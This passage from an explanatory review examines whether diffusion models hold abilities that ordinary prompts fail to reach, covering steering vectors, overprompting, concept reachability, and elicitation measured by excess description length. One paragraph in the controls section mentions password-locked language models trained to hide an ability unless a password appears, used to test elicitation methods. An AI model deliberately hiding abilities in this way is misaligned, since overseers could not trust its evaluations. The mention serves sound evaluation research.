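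Park and colleagues concede several limits. They combine concepts in a simple way, whereas real-world concepts are often hierarchical (a poodle is a kind of dog) or relational (a cup is to the left of a plate). They also assume that concepts correspond to directions in a vector space, and most of their evidence comes from synthetic data.

The limit on relations matters most for the method, because it is unclear what one would add to an embedding to move a cup to the left of a plate. Unseen combinations also seem to be hardest when they involve relations. *When Do Diffusion Models learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* held out up to eight diagonals from ten-by-ten grids of combinations, but kept every individual colour, count and angle in training. The models had the least trouble assigning familiar colours to two objects in new pairings, more trouble combining colours with counts, and the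 most trouble combining colours with spatial relations. These scores measure what the models draw from ordinary conditioning inputs, so they do not show how many failures come from a missing ability and how many from a prompt that fails to reach an ability the model has.

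## The case that training data and captions decide what a prompt can reach

Aparicio Rodriguez, Miscouridou and Borovykh (2025), in *Concept Reachability in Diffusion Models*, studied why prompts fail by training models on deliberately flawed datasets and comparing ordinary prompting with steering. They tested three kinds of flaw: concepts that are rare, concepts that always occur together, and captions that omit a concept. They conclude that prompts fail where the data leave words and images badly matched, and that steering can often still produce the picture. On this view, the gap between prompting and steering can remain in a finished model instead of being a temporary stage of training, because more training on the same data doesn't repair the mismatch.

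Reachability here is the share of generated images that contain the target combination. Each combination has a separate reachability for ordinary prompting and for each steering method. Reachability is easier to measure than capability as Park and colleagues define it, but it is a narrower measure, because a model may be able to draw something that no tested method can reliably produce.

### Two overlapping shapes

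Each training picture is 64 by 64 pixels and shows two shapes on a black background, one partly covering the other. The shapes are circles, triangles and squares in red, green or blue, and the two in a picture never share a colour. That makes 54 combinations, with 1,000 images of each. Every caption follows the pattern of "a red triangle behind a green square", so it names four concepts: back colour, back shape, front colour and front shape.

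The model here receives words instead of colour values. A pretrained language network, T5-small, turns each caption into a text embedding with 512 numbers for each of ten tokens (words or pieces of words). Its weights stay fixed while a small U-Net learns to use the embeddings. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues trained the U-Net for 70 passes through the data and averaged their results over four random seeds. When they cut the images of some combinations, they added images of others to keep the total near 54,000.

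A prompt could fail because the text encoder loses its word order, so the choice of encoder matters. In *Skews in the Phenomenon Space Hinder Generalization in Text-to-Image Generation*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers to recover each noun's positional role from its text encoding. The classifiers worked almost perfectly for T5 but did not generalize for CLIP, another widely used encoder. Lost word order therefore probably doesn't explain the failures below.

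### Fitting a vector to the target

Park and colleagues chose a direction, "more blue", and exaggerated it. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues instead let an optimizer find the change. They took pictures of the target combination, paired them with a starting caption, and added noise to them as in training. The U-Net then guessed the noise with an extra vector v added to its internal signals. In the notation used earlier, with e for the text embedding of the starting caption, the loss is

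‖ε − ε̂(z, e + v)‖²

The vector v is trained with the ordinary training loss while the network's weights stay frozen. Training starts with v at zero and runs for 5,000 steps. During generation, the sampler adds the trained v at every denoising step. Fitting v requires pictures of the target, so v could carry information that the model lacked.

The researchers tried v in two places: the text embedding, where it has 5,120 numbers, and the output of the U-Net's bottleneck, where it has 8,192. The bottleneck is the middle of the network, where the image is at its lowest resolution. Its output changes as the image takes shape, while the text embedding is the same at every denoising step.

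Steering the text embedding can in principle do anything that another caption of equal length could do, because the difference between the two captions' embeddings is a possible v. It can also produce embeddings that no caption gives. There is no guarantee that steering the bottleneck can reproduce another caption's effect.

The results on balanced data fit this reasoning. Steering the text embedding of "a green triangle behind a red triangle" reached the tested targets with accuracy above 0.9, as did prompting for them directly. Steering at the bottleneck was less accurate when the target differed from the starting caption in more concepts. It also tended to be less accurate when the optimizer found a longer vector, which suggests that only small changes work well there. The researchers therefore started most later experiments from a caption that already described the target.

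### Rare and missing concepts

Leaving a combination out of training did not by itself produce a gap. In three tests, Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues removed only the target combination and kept the other 53. Reachability generally stayed high, and ordinary prompting did best, slightly ahead of text-embedding steering.

This looks different from the circle experiment, where ordinary prompting failed in some runs. A likely reason is the variety of pairings in the training data. Small circles occur in only one colour in the four-cell grid, while the 53 remaining combinations still include every shape in every colour and in both positions. Sethi and colleagues measured the effect of such variety in models trained on about 15,000 images each. Accuracy on unseen colour-shape pairs was near 40% when each shape appeared in two colours on average, between 59% and 100% with four, and 100% with six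 or more. Their networks differ from the one in the circle experiment, and the weak colour signal also made that experiment harder, so variety may be only part of the explanation.

Next, Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues made one concept at a time rare in the training data. The target was a red triangle behind a green square, so they reduced the number of images with a red back shape, a triangular back shape, a green front shape or a square front shape. Reachability fell slowly until the concept was present in about 1% of the images, then fell steeply. One per cent is 540 images, including about 30 of the target itself if the cuts were spread evenly. Below that level, steering generally held up better than prompting.

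At zero, the concept never occurs in that position, although it still occurs in the other one. For instance, the training pictures may show red only on front shapes, and the model now has to put it on a back shape. Prompting failed in this test, but text-embedding steering still produced the target more than half the time when no training picture had a square in front. Every square in that training set was partly covered, so the model had to draw a whole square after training only on incomplete ones. This was the best case. Other missing concepts were harder to reach, and sometimes every method's success rate was close to zero.

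Chang and colleagues found that whether longer training fixes prompts like these depends on what is missing from the training data. They trained models on pairs of icons, one above the other, with captions that used either "on top of" or "at the bottom of", so that an icon's place in the picture could vary independently of its place in the sentence. When some icons never appeared in one of the two picture positions, accuracy on new pairs levelled off short of 100%, and below 50% for small sets of icons. When all icons appeared in both picture positions but some never appeared in one of the two sentence positions, nearly all the models eventually reached perfect or near-perfect accuracy on new pairs, though later than they mastered the training pairs.

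A prompt can be slow to start working for one kind of gap in the training data and stay unreliable for another. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues' design can't separate these two kinds of gap. Their captions always name the back shape first, so removing red back shapes from the pictures also removes the word "red" from the first half of the captions.

### Concepts that always occur together

In another dataset, the back shape was blue if and only if it was a circle, so the model never saw a blue triangle or a red circle at the back. Because "blue" and "circle" always appear together for back shapes, the model can draw every training picture correctly without working out which word stands for the colour and which for the shape. The front shapes still include blue triangles and red circles, but the model has to apply what it learns from them to the back shapes.

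Ordinary prompting mostly failed to separate colour from shape. Steering, especially of the text embedding, reached moderately high accuracy on average for both blue non-circles and non-blue circles. The model had therefore partly separated the two concepts, even though the captions did not let users prompt for one without the other. This is the study's closest result to Park and colleagues' hidden capability.

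The researchers then added some pictures of blue shapes other than circles at the back. Reachability for such shapes rose quickly, as expected. It also tended to rise for non-blue circles, which the new pictures did not include. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that the model learns what "circle" means by contrast, once "blue" no longer implies it. A second test, which tied red to triangles at the front, gave a similar but more variable result. These tests are good evidence for the data-centred view, since a modest change to the training set made prompts work better for a combination still missing from it.

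### Captions that omit a concept

The last kind of damage changes only the captions. All 54 combinations stay in the training set in equal numbers. To remove the back colour, for example, the researchers shortened every caption to the form "a triangle behind a green square". They then tested ten randomly chosen combinations, prompting with the full description and steering from a caption that named only what the training captions had named.

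Steering beat prompting at every level of omission, but both got much worse as the captions lost information. With fewer than two concepts specified, average accuracy fell below 0.30. Models usually got the named concepts right but performed at about chance on the omitted ones.

The chance levels are easy to work out for a model that draws every named concept correctly and picks the others at random from the training combinations.

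| Concepts missing from the captions | Expected share of correct pictures |
|---|---|
| One colour | 1 in 2 |
| One shape | 1 in 3 |
| Back colour and back shape | 1 in 6 |
| Everything except front shape | 1 in 18 |
| Everything | 1 in 54 |

Unlike in the earlier failures, the training pictures include the target combination and the model can draw it. If the captions never mention the back colour, the model will still put a red triangle behind a green square about half the time, but the user has no reliable way to choose red. Training doesn't teach the model to follow a prompt for the back colour, because a caption that omits that colour can't help the network tell it from noise. The random noise at the start of generation presumably determines the colour instead.

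The steering result is more surprising because the optimizer used pictures of the target and could adjust thousands of numbers, yet still couldn't make the model produce red reliably. Starting from the full description made almost no difference. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues infer that captions organize the model's internal space, so a concept that captions don't name has no clear direction to steer along. But they tested only constant vectors at two sites, and a more flexible intervention might do better. They report in an appendix that steering in Stable Diffusion was also limited for a concept that captions rarely specify, and that reachability stayed near chance for unspecified attributes in photographs of faces.

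*Boogu-Image-0.1*, a 2026 technical report on a larger open image model, describes the same problem. It states that captions define what the model can learn, and that neither prompt rewriting nor extra sampling can recover what the captions never described. The shape experiment suggests that the claim about sampling is too strong. If half the pictures have the correct back colour, four attempts will include at least one correct picture about 94% of the time, although someone then has to pick it out.

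Omitting a concept from a caption does less harm when the rest of the caption implies it. In *Moving Alphabet*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained text-to-video models on letters moving across a dark screen and removed one attribute from every caption. When the captions omitted the direction of movement, the generated directions stayed evenly spread, as in the training videos, because the captions still gave each letter's start and end positions. When they omitted colour or size, the generated colours or sizes drifted away from chance, and in different ways in each training run. One run might overproduce a colour that another rarely produced.

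Zheng and colleagues also found that wrong words do more damage than missing ones. When they replaced half of the stated attributes with random wrong values, colour accuracy fell from 0.95 to 0.21. Further training on a small set of correct captions recovered at most 55% of the lost pixel accuracy in moderately corrupted models.

### Masking the word "red"

Park and colleagues studied a milder form of omission. Captions seldom say "red strawberry", for example, so a model may treat red as part of what "strawberry" means and draw a red strawberry when asked for a yellow one. To imitate this, they trained models on red circles, blue circles and red triangles, and tested them on blue triangles. They masked the word "red" in a chosen share of the red triangle descriptions, but left the circle descriptions and the test prompt complete.

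With no masking, the prompt for a blue triangle produced a blue triangle. As the researchers masked more of the descriptions, the triangles turned purple and then, at 100% masking, red. Reaching 80% accuracy also took more training steps as masking increased.

Park and colleagues summarize this in an equation like their earlier one. With z₁ for colour (0 for red, 1 for blue), z₂ for shape (1 for triangle) and m for the percentage of masked descriptions, the position in concept space rolls down the hill

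L = ((1 − 0.01m) − z₁)² + (1 − z₂)²

The lowest point is at z₂ = 1 and z₁ = 1 − 0.01m. It is blue when m is 0, halfway between red and blue when m is 50, and red when m is 100. The equation matches the drift in colour but doesn't explain it, because the researchers assumed that the target shifts in proportion to the masking. It also gives every run with the same masking the same endpoint, but the actual endpoints differed.

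At 50% masking, ordinary prompting still failed in three of five runs after 2,000 training steps. With overprompting, the models reached 100% accuracy after about 1,000 steps. So half the descriptions of red triangles were enough to teach the models a usable distinction between colour and shape, but ordinary prompts often didn't elicit it. The three failing runs might have succeeded with more training, since 2,000 steps is a tenth of the length of the circle runs.

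Light masking can be harmful too. In *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?*, Farid, Sahay and colleagues (2025) trained diffusion models on simple shapes and dropped each factor from the conditioning 10% of the time. The models then failed to generate several unseen combinations, even though the test prompts were complete. They scored only ordinary conditioning. Given Park and colleagues' result, an exaggerated prompt might have produced some of those combinations, but nobody has reported that test.

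### Where the two studies agree and differ

In both studies, ordinary prompting can understate what a model can draw, and incomplete descriptions in training make this worse. An intervention works well in both when the data contain some evidence that two concepts are separate, such as the other half of the red-triangle descriptions, or the blue triangles in front when blue and circle are tied at the back.

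The two studies seem to disagree about omitted words, but they removed them from very different shares of the captions. Park and colleagues found that overprompting succeeded completely, but they report it only at 50% masking, and only red triangles lost their colour word, so about one training description in six was incomplete. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues removed the concept from every caption, and steering with an optimized vector helped little. Their model had no examples from which to learn the link between word and picture, while Park and colleagues' model still had half of them.

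The studies also differ in what they show about timing. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues tested only finished models, not copies saved during training. Their results show that a gap can remain after 70 passes through the data, but not when the ability behind it appeared. They also do not report whether even longer training would have closed the gap.

The two explanations are compatible. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues suggest why the second of Park and colleagues' two phases may never finish. If the training data contain no example of the target description, no training step directly corrects the model's response to it. The prompt then works only if what the model learns from other descriptions carries over, which is less likely when pairings are few, concepts are tied or words are missing. That would account for the circle runs in which prompting never became reliable, but it doesn't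 explain why other runs on the same kind of data succeeded.

Overprompting Park and colleagues' models at 100% masking would provide a direct comparison. Those models draw red triangles when prompted for blue ones, but they have learned from the circles what "blue" means. If strengthening "blue" in the prompt turned the triangles blue, then even omitting the colour from every triangle caption would only have hidden the ability to draw blue triangles. If the triangles stayed red at every strength, the missing words would have prevented the model from learning to control their colour at all.

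## Does the intervention reveal an ability or supply it?

Overprompting, latent interventions and fitted steering vectors have all produced pictures that ordinary prompting didn't. These results don't prove that the models had a hidden ability, because the intervention may have supplied part of it. The more freedom researchers have to design and tune an intervention, the less they learn about the model when the intervention succeeds. In the extreme case, a long enough steering vector could encode the target picture, and a network that only decoded the vector would seem to have the ability.

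The circle study was a spotlight paper at NeurIPS 2024, a large machine-learning conference, under its earlier title, *Capability v.s. Behavior in Compositional Generalization*. No published critique of it seems to make the sceptic's objection directly. A sceptic has to build the case from general work on elicitation, most of it on language models, where the same doubt arises whenever a little extra training improves a model's score.

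### How much each intervention could contribute

A rough way to compare the interventions is to count the bits of information that the researchers could put into them.

| Intervention | What the researchers set | Upper limit in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Overprompting | one of 5 colours | 2.3 |
| Linear latent intervention | one of 16 pairs of strengths | 4 |
| Fitted vector in the text embedding | 5,120 numbers | 163,840 |
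| Fitted vector at the bottleneck | 8,192 numbers | 262,144 |

The last two rows assume 32 bits per number. An uncompressed 64-by-64 colour picture takes 98,304 bits, so either fitted vector could in principle hold one. In practice it would hold far less, because trained parameters rarely come close to the limit set by their bit length (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026, *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*). The first two rows are too low because they leave out what the researchers already knew. The researchers pushed towards blue because they had seen the model draw small circles in red.

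A few bits of information can help a model a lot. Two bits are enough to identify the answer to a multiple-choice question with four options. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a small language model improved its answers by sending yes-or-no questions to a stronger model. With ten bits or fewer, it recovered 23% to 72% of the performance gap on easier benchmarks and 7% to 38% on harder ones. It would be odd to credit the small model alone with the improved answers.

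Whatever else the interventions supplied in the circle experiment, they did not supply the drawing. Two bits can single out the small blue circle among the four classes, but the ordinary description had already done that. The network still has to produce a 32-by-32 picture containing a round blue patch of the right size, and a choice among 16 settings can't specify the pixels.

A more serious worry is that Park and colleagues could have supplied the separation of colour from size themselves. The model's signal for "blue" may have carried some "large" with it, which the latent intervention then subtracts. If the model had not yet separated the two, the researchers may have done by hand what they say the model had learned to do. Overprompting is the best answer to this worry, because it leaves the size value alone and subtracts nothing, yet it started to work at about the same training step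 as the latent intervention.

The fitted vectors of Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues raise more doubt about whether the ability was already there, since an optimizer made them from pictures of the target. The researchers acknowledge this dependence as a limitation, mainly because such pictures may be hard to get for real concepts. The cases where fitting failed partly answer the doubt. When the training captions never named a concept, fitting a vector to pictures of it barely helped, although the vector had the same number of free values. An intervention that could make the network produce any picture would have succeeded there too, so the U-Net, which has 3.7 million parameters, evidently limits what the vector can do.

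The sceptic's reading is most plausible for the result with no front squares in training. Text-embedding steering produced the target more than half the time, but the vector was optimized on images of whole squares in front, which were absent from the model's training data. The missing part was small, since at least 59% of every back square was visible in the balanced dataset. Even so, the vector might have carried some of the instructions for completing the shape. One test would be to fit the vector on one combination and use it with another caption. If a vector fitted on a green square in front also turned a red circle in front into a red square, it would be selecting "square" as a reusable concept. If it worked only for the combination it was fitted on, it would look more like stored instructions for that picture.

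### What picking the best setting does to a score

Park and colleagues report only the best of the five overprompting colours, and presumably only the best of the 16 latent settings. Picking the maximum inflates the score even if all the settings are equally good, because the highest score partly reflects chance differences between batches of pictures.

The size of this effect is easy to estimate. Suppose every setting has the same true accuracy p, and the researchers score each on its own 32 pictures, as many as they used for the concept-space plots. A single score then has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/32), which is 0.088 when p is 0.5. The largest of five draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, and the largest of 16 lies 1.77 above it. The expected best scores are therefore

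0.5 + 1.16 × 0.088 ≈ 0.60 for five settings

0.5 + 1.77 × 0.088 ≈ 0.66 for 16 settings

The normal approximation is poor near zero, so the first two rows below use the exact binomial distribution.

| True accuracy of every setting | Average best of 5 | Average best of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | 7% |
| 10% | 16% | 20% |
| 50% | 60% | 66% |

So choosing the best of 16 settings can make a mediocre method look better, but it can't turn an accuracy near zero into one near 100%. Even if every setting had a true accuracy of 50%, the chance that at least one would get 29 or more of its 32 pictures right is about one in 49,000. Luck is therefore not a plausible explanation for the runs where ordinary prompting failed and both interventions worked.

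The calculation's assumptions mostly exaggerate the effect. If the researchers started every setting from the same random noise, the scores would rise and fall together and the maximum would be less inflated. The maximum would also be less inflated if some settings are really better than others, because the top score then depends more on quality and less on luck. Generating 1,000 pictures per setting would also reduce the inflation, so that the best of 16 would average about 53% instead of 66%.

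Selection matters more for timing. The ability counts as having arrived when accuracy reaches 50%. Under the same assumptions, the best of five settings reaches that mark when the true accuracy is only about 40%, and the best of 16 when it is about 35%. The interventions would therefore seem to start working somewhat earlier than they do. The size of this error in steps depends on how fast accuracy climbs, and if the climb is steep, the error is small compared with a lead of 2,000 steps. Anyone repeating the experiment could remove the problem by choosing the setting on one batch of pictures and scoring it on another.

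### One strong blue behind both interventions

Park and colleagues treat the agreement between overprompting and the latent intervention as a sign that both detect the same underlying ability. Agreement would be good evidence of that if the methods were independent, but they overlap considerably. The intense blue used to define the latent "blue" direction is also the strongest colour in the overprompting set, and both methods embed it with the same networks.

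If the embedding networks were nearly linear, the two methods would push the signal in similar directions. They would then tend to start working at about the same time, whether the U-Net had suddenly acquired an ability or was gradually becoming more sensitive to that push. The same lenient image classifier also scores both methods. The shared timing still shows that the result doesn't depend on the details of one procedure, but it shouldn't count as two separate confirmations.

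Two other experiments in the paper depend less on that colour. One is the embedding swap, which does not require choosing a "blue" direction but does use thousands of weights from later in training.

The other intervention uses classifier-free guidance. The sceptic's objection applies to it least, since guidance strengthens the whole description without singling out the neglected concept. Park and colleagues found that guidance became effective only after the model's path through concept space had turned. The turn appeared at every guidance strength they tried, and was perhaps sharper than without guidance. This supports their claim that a model has to acquire something before a stronger signal can help. It is weaker evidence that the model has an ability that prompting misses, because it doesn't show that guidance works in the runs where the ordinary description failed.

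### Teaching and elicitation

Language-model researchers have tried to measure whether fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on a smaller, specialized dataset, brings out something the model could already do (elicitation) or gives it an ability it lacked (teaching). Scores alone don't distinguish the two, because a model with a latent ability and a model without it can both fail before fine-tuning and succeed equally well afterward. Donoway and colleagues propose measuring how much generalizable information the model absorbs during fine-tuning.

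Their measure is called excess description length, or EDL. The training data consist of inputs x with correct labels y. Before the model trains on example i, it assigns a probability p to that example's label. The cost of the label in bits is

ℓᵢ = −log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

A label to which the model gave a probability near one takes almost no bits to encode, and a label to which it gave a probability of one half takes one bit. After each example, or in practice each batch, the model trains on it. The total over the first pass through n examples is the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who has the same starting model and training procedure and all the inputs. The receiver can decode each label and train on it, and so keep an identical copy of the model.

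Some of those bits are wasted on noise that no model could predict. To remove them, Donoway and colleagues subtract what n fresh labels would cost the finished model, whose average cost per test label is L:

EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n · L

A made-up task with yes-or-no labels shows how this works. One model already has the skill and needs only one example to identify the task. Its first label takes 1 bit to encode, and each later label takes 0.1 bits. Another model has to learn the skill from scratch, so each of its first 400 labels takes 1 bit and each later label takes 0.1 bits. In a third case, the labels are coin flips.

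| Case | Training labels | Cost during training | Cost for the finished model | EDL | EDL per label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | 10 | 1.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Elicitation | 100 | 10.9 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.009 |
| Teaching | 300 | 300 | 300 | 0 | 0 |
| Teaching | 500 | 410 | 50 | 360 | 0.72 |
| Random labels | 500 | 500 | 500 | 0 | 0 |

Elicitation and teaching both reach the same performance here, 0.1 bits per label, but teaching takes 400 times as much information. As the dataset grows, EDL per label falls steadily in elicitation because the extra examples are redundant, but in teaching it first rises because early examples don't help until the model has seen enough of them. Donoway and colleagues illustrate this delay with a task made of several concepts, where the model can't generalize until it has seen every concept. With ten equally common concepts, that takes about 29 examples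 on average.

The coin flips show that EDL doesn't measure effort. A model can memorize every random label, but it gets no better at predicting new ones, so the expected EDL is zero.

Elicitation can take so little training because an example may only have to show which task the user wants. Donoway and colleagues mention the question "What is 2 + 2?", which can be correctly answered with "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2", depending on the setting. A model that can give all three answers needs one example to pick the right one. Park and colleagues make a similar claim about the circle model, that its U-Net can draw the small blue circle and lacks only a signal that selects it.

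*Bits That Count*, presented at ICML in 2026, applies the measure to language models. Elicitation needed orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance, and in many cases a few bits in a single example unlocked a large part of a model's maximum performance. The tasks ranged from arithmetic and reading comprehension to multi-step reasoning.

The most persuasive evidence is an experiment that changes what the model knows beforehand. Donoway and colleagues report that when a model was first taught a skill such as multiplication, training it on a later task that used the skill became elicitation rather than teaching. The information thresholds for that task fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. They also found that small add-on modules begin to do worse than full fine-tuning at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits absorbed per trainable parameter for elicitation, and at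 more than 1 bit for teaching.

EDL alone doesn't settle whether the intervention reveals an ability or supplies it. EDL depends on the training procedure, so changing the learning rate can change the result. It measures improvement in prediction but doesn't identify the cause. Models also learn the required answer format quickly, which can produce an early burst of apparent progress, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer. The framework covers supervised fine-tuning, but overprompting and the latent intervention don't change any weights.

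EDL suits the fitted steering vectors better, since an optimizer trains them on examples. A diffusion model's loss can be converted into an upper limit on the bits needed to encode a picture, so researchers could record the loss on each target picture before training the vector on it and compute something like EDL. More crudely, they could fit the vector on one, ten or a hundred target pictures and see how many are needed.

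### How few parameters are enough

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (NeurIPS 2025) limits how many weights fine-tuning may change. The experimenters picked weights at random to train and froze the rest. Training only 10 to 100 weights recovered up to 50% of the performance gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. Across several model families and sizes, an S-shaped logistic curve fits the relation between the number of trained weights and the share of the gap recovered.

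A hundred 32-bit weights hold at most 3,200 bits, about as much as 400 characters of plain text. It's hard to see how a language model could learn a demanding skill from so little information, so most of what the fine-tuned model uses must have been in the original model already. The 50% figure needs some care, because if the original model failed partly by formatting its answers badly, the first few weights may have done little more than fix the format.

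The fitted vector in the shape experiment has 5,120 numbers, which is within the range that recovered 95% of the gap in language models. But the U-Net has only 3.7 million parameters, far fewer than those models, so a few thousand numbers are a much larger addition relative to its size. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the vector only revealed an ability the U-Net already had.

Reasoning models give similar results. Ward, Riechers and Shai trained a very small adapter (a set of added weights) for Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, a 32-billion-parameter model. The adapter had rank 1, meaning that it changes each weight matrix by the product of one column of numbers and one row. For a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix, that takes 2,000 numbers instead of a million. The adapter recovered 73% to 90% of the reasoning performance of full fine-tuning.

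The small size of an intervention doesn't prove that it elicited an existing ability, so it helps to try the same intervention on weaker models. In *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs*, fine-tuning on 29 worked examples of reasoning recovered much of the reasoning performance in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The 1.5-billion and 7-billion versions gained little or got worse, even though they got better at predicting held-out text. If the 29 examples had supplied the skill, the smaller models should have benefited too. But smaller models may just learn more slowly, so teaching the prerequisite in advance, as Donoway and colleagues did, is the cleaner test.

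### Controls that would decide the matter

The circle study has in effect already tested weaker models, because it tried the same interventions on earlier checkpoints (copies saved during training). They failed there, so the settings can't produce a small blue circle by themselves. For some seeds, poor embeddings don't explain the failures, because swapping in the finished embedding networks didn't make the early U-Net draw the picture much sooner either. The swap matters because the "blue" direction presumably came from each checkpoint's own embedding networks, and an early network might give a bad direction even if the U-Net could already draw the circle. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues fitted vectors only for finished models. Fitting them for early checkpoints, and for a U-Net with random weights, would show how much an optimizer can extract from a network that hasn't learned the concepts.

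Another useful control is to build the direction without any pictures of the target. Park and colleagues mostly meet this condition because they derive their direction from a list of colour values, although they used scores on the target class to choose which strength to count. The vectors in the reachability study don't meet it. For instance, when the back shape was blue only if it was a circle, researchers could build a "blue" vector from front shapes, where blue triangles occurred, and then try to transfer it to the back.

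Park and colleagues do not report a test that pushes the model by the same amount in random directions. In a space of 256 dimensions, a random direction typically has only about 6% of its length along any given direction, so it would hardly push towards blue. If random pushes also produced small blue circles, almost any disturbance would be enough to move the model away from the small red one, and the "blue" direction would have no special role. A fair comparison would give the random directions as many tries as the real one and report the best of 16 for both.

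Calibrating all of these methods on models whose abilities are known would help. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* does this for language models by training them to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password, and *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) compares elicitation techniques on such models. A circle model could be trained on all four classes but taught to draw small red circles for the ordinary description of small blue ones unless an extra number was switched on. A second model would be trained without any blue circles. A fair intervention should elicit small blue circles from the first model and fail on the second. The models are small enough to run the whole comparison in an afternoon.

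## Does the ability arrive suddenly?

Park and colleagues hypothesize that the ability arrives in a phase transition, an abrupt change. But interventions could work before prompts do even without a sudden change. The model's response to "blue" could strengthen smoothly throughout training, and a strong intervention would then turn the picture from red to blue earlier in training than a prompt, which has a weaker effect.

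### How a smooth change can produce a gap

Here is a made-up model that draws a blue circle whenever its colour score is above zero, and a red one otherwise:

colour score = g · u − 0.15

The number u is the blue value in the prompt minus the red value, and g is how strongly the network responds to that difference. The 0.15 represents a tendency to draw small circles in red. In this example, g grows from 0 to 1 over 10,000 training steps, rising by the same amount at every step.

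The ordinary prompt, with u = 0.2, works only once g reaches 0.75, at step 7,500. A stronger prompt, with u = 0.5, works from step 3,000, and the strongest, with u = 0.9, from about step 1,670. For nearly 6,000 steps, this model seems to have a hidden capability, because the strongest prompt works and the ordinary one doesn't.

Its success rate would also seem to jump, because a classifier that has to choose between red and blue turns a small change in the score into a large change in accuracy. Suppose the score varies randomly between pictures, with a standard deviation of 0.02. With the strongest prompt, the share of blue circles would then climb from 25% to 75% in about 300 steps, while g rises by only 0.03.

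The same formula can reproduce the pattern in the runs where ordinary prompting never worked. If g stopped growing at 0.4, the strongest prompt would keep succeeding but the ordinary prompt would never work.

### Comparing the two accounts with the circle runs

Straight-line growth doesn't fit the real experiment. The three values of u above match colours that Park and colleagues used, and the strongest is 4.5 times the ordinary one. If g grew in a straight line from zero and the strongest prompt began to work at step 6,000, the ordinary one would have to wait until step 27,000, after the end of training. In the runs where it succeeded, it took only until about step 8,000. So g would have to grow 4.5-fold in some 2,000 steps, for instance by doubling every 920 steps. (This assumes that the strongest colour was the first to work.)

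The table shows when each of the five colours would start to work in the made-up model under both kinds of growth.

| Blue value in the prompt | u | Straight-line growth | Doubling every 920 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 (ordinary) | 0.2 | 7,500 | 8,000 |
| 0.65 | 0.3 | 5,000 | 7,460 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 3,000 | 6,780 |
| 0.85 | 0.7 | 2,140 | 6,330 |
| 0.95 | 0.9 | 1,670 | 6,000 |

If the ability grows smoothly, stronger colours start to work earlier than weaker ones. If it arrives all at once, the exaggerated colours should start to work at nearly the same step. Separate success curves for the five colours would help to distinguish these accounts, but Park and colleagues report only the best of the five.

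A stronger latent intervention would be another test. The largest setting tested multiplies the "blue" part of the embedding by about five. If a tenfold boost worked about 900 steps earlier, that would favour smooth growth. If it failed until the same step, that would favour a transition, unless such an extreme embedding breaks the picture.

Two results support a transition. One is that both interventions start to work at about the same step in every seed. The agreement between the two methods is weak evidence because their maximum strengths were similar, at 4.5-fold for overprompting and fivefold for the latent intervention. With a doubling time of 920 steps, that difference would shift the start by only about 140 steps. The agreement across seeds is harder to explain by smooth growth. Smooth growth would produce it only if the data determined how fast g grew, whatever the starting weights,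 and g then levelled off at a different height in each run.

Classifier-free guidance also did not remove the turn in the model's path, and it did not help before the turn. Park and colleagues reasoned that stronger guidance should have made the turn disappear if the model had acquired the ability gradually.

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because guidance amplifies the difference between the predictions with and without a description. If the blank description is neutral between red and blue, guidance roughly multiplies the whole colour score, including the −0.15. A negative score stays negative however strong the guidance is, so the circles turn blue at the same step, only more abruptly, and the made-up model would pass the test too. In the real model, the blank description probably leans towards red, since two-thirds of the training circles are red. Guidance could then help somewhat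 earlier, by an amount that depends on how red the blank pictures are.

### Simple networks that follow curved paths

Smooth training can also bend a model's path through concept space. The one-layer network in *Swing-by Dynamics in Concept Learning and Compositional Generalization* learns each concept at its own steady rate. Let x be the learned share of the weaker concept and y that of the stronger one. With the rates of 0.5 and 2 from the earlier example, the formulas combine into

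1 − y = (1 − x)⁴

When the network has learned half of the weaker concept, it has learned 94% of the stronger one. If one signal is five times as strong as the other, the exponent becomes about 25, and the network has learned 93% of the stronger concept by the time it has learned 10% of the weaker one. Its path in concept space then runs almost straight towards a training class before turning a tight corner. Unlike the two-layer network's path, which can double back, this one never does, but with only a few saved copies of the network, the corner would be hard to distinguish from a sudden change of direction.

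The two-layer network also shows why a response might grow slowly and then quickly. Let w be the weight that carries one concept from input to output, with w = 1 meaning that the network has learned it fully. Leaving out the influence of the other weights, the training equation reduces to

dw/dt = 2r · w · (1 − w)

where r is the concept's learning rate in the one-layer network. While w is small, it grows exponentially, and it slows down as it nears 1. With r = 1 and a starting weight of 0.001, w takes 2.4 units of time to reach 0.1 and another 2.2 to reach 0.9. With a starting weight of one millionth, the wait for 0.1 lengthens to 5.8 units, but the rise from there still takes 2.2. The smaller the starting weight, the more the curve looks like a long period of nothing followed by a sudden event, although the same equation holds throughout.

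Park and colleagues put this S-shaped curve into their descriptive equation by hand. Here ordinary training produces it, along with the kind of exponential growth that the smooth account would need to explain the circle runs.

The shape of the path also depends on factors that have little to do with whether the network has an ability. Making the data more varied along the weaker concept could lead the network to learn that concept first. The detour was strongest when the data had few dimensions. With 64 dimensions, the error on the unseen combination fell more slowly for a while but didn't rise.

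A turn by itself therefore shows that the weaker concept has begun to change the model's output, but not that the model has finished learning that concept or that the change inside the network was abrupt.

### Multiplying several gradual skills

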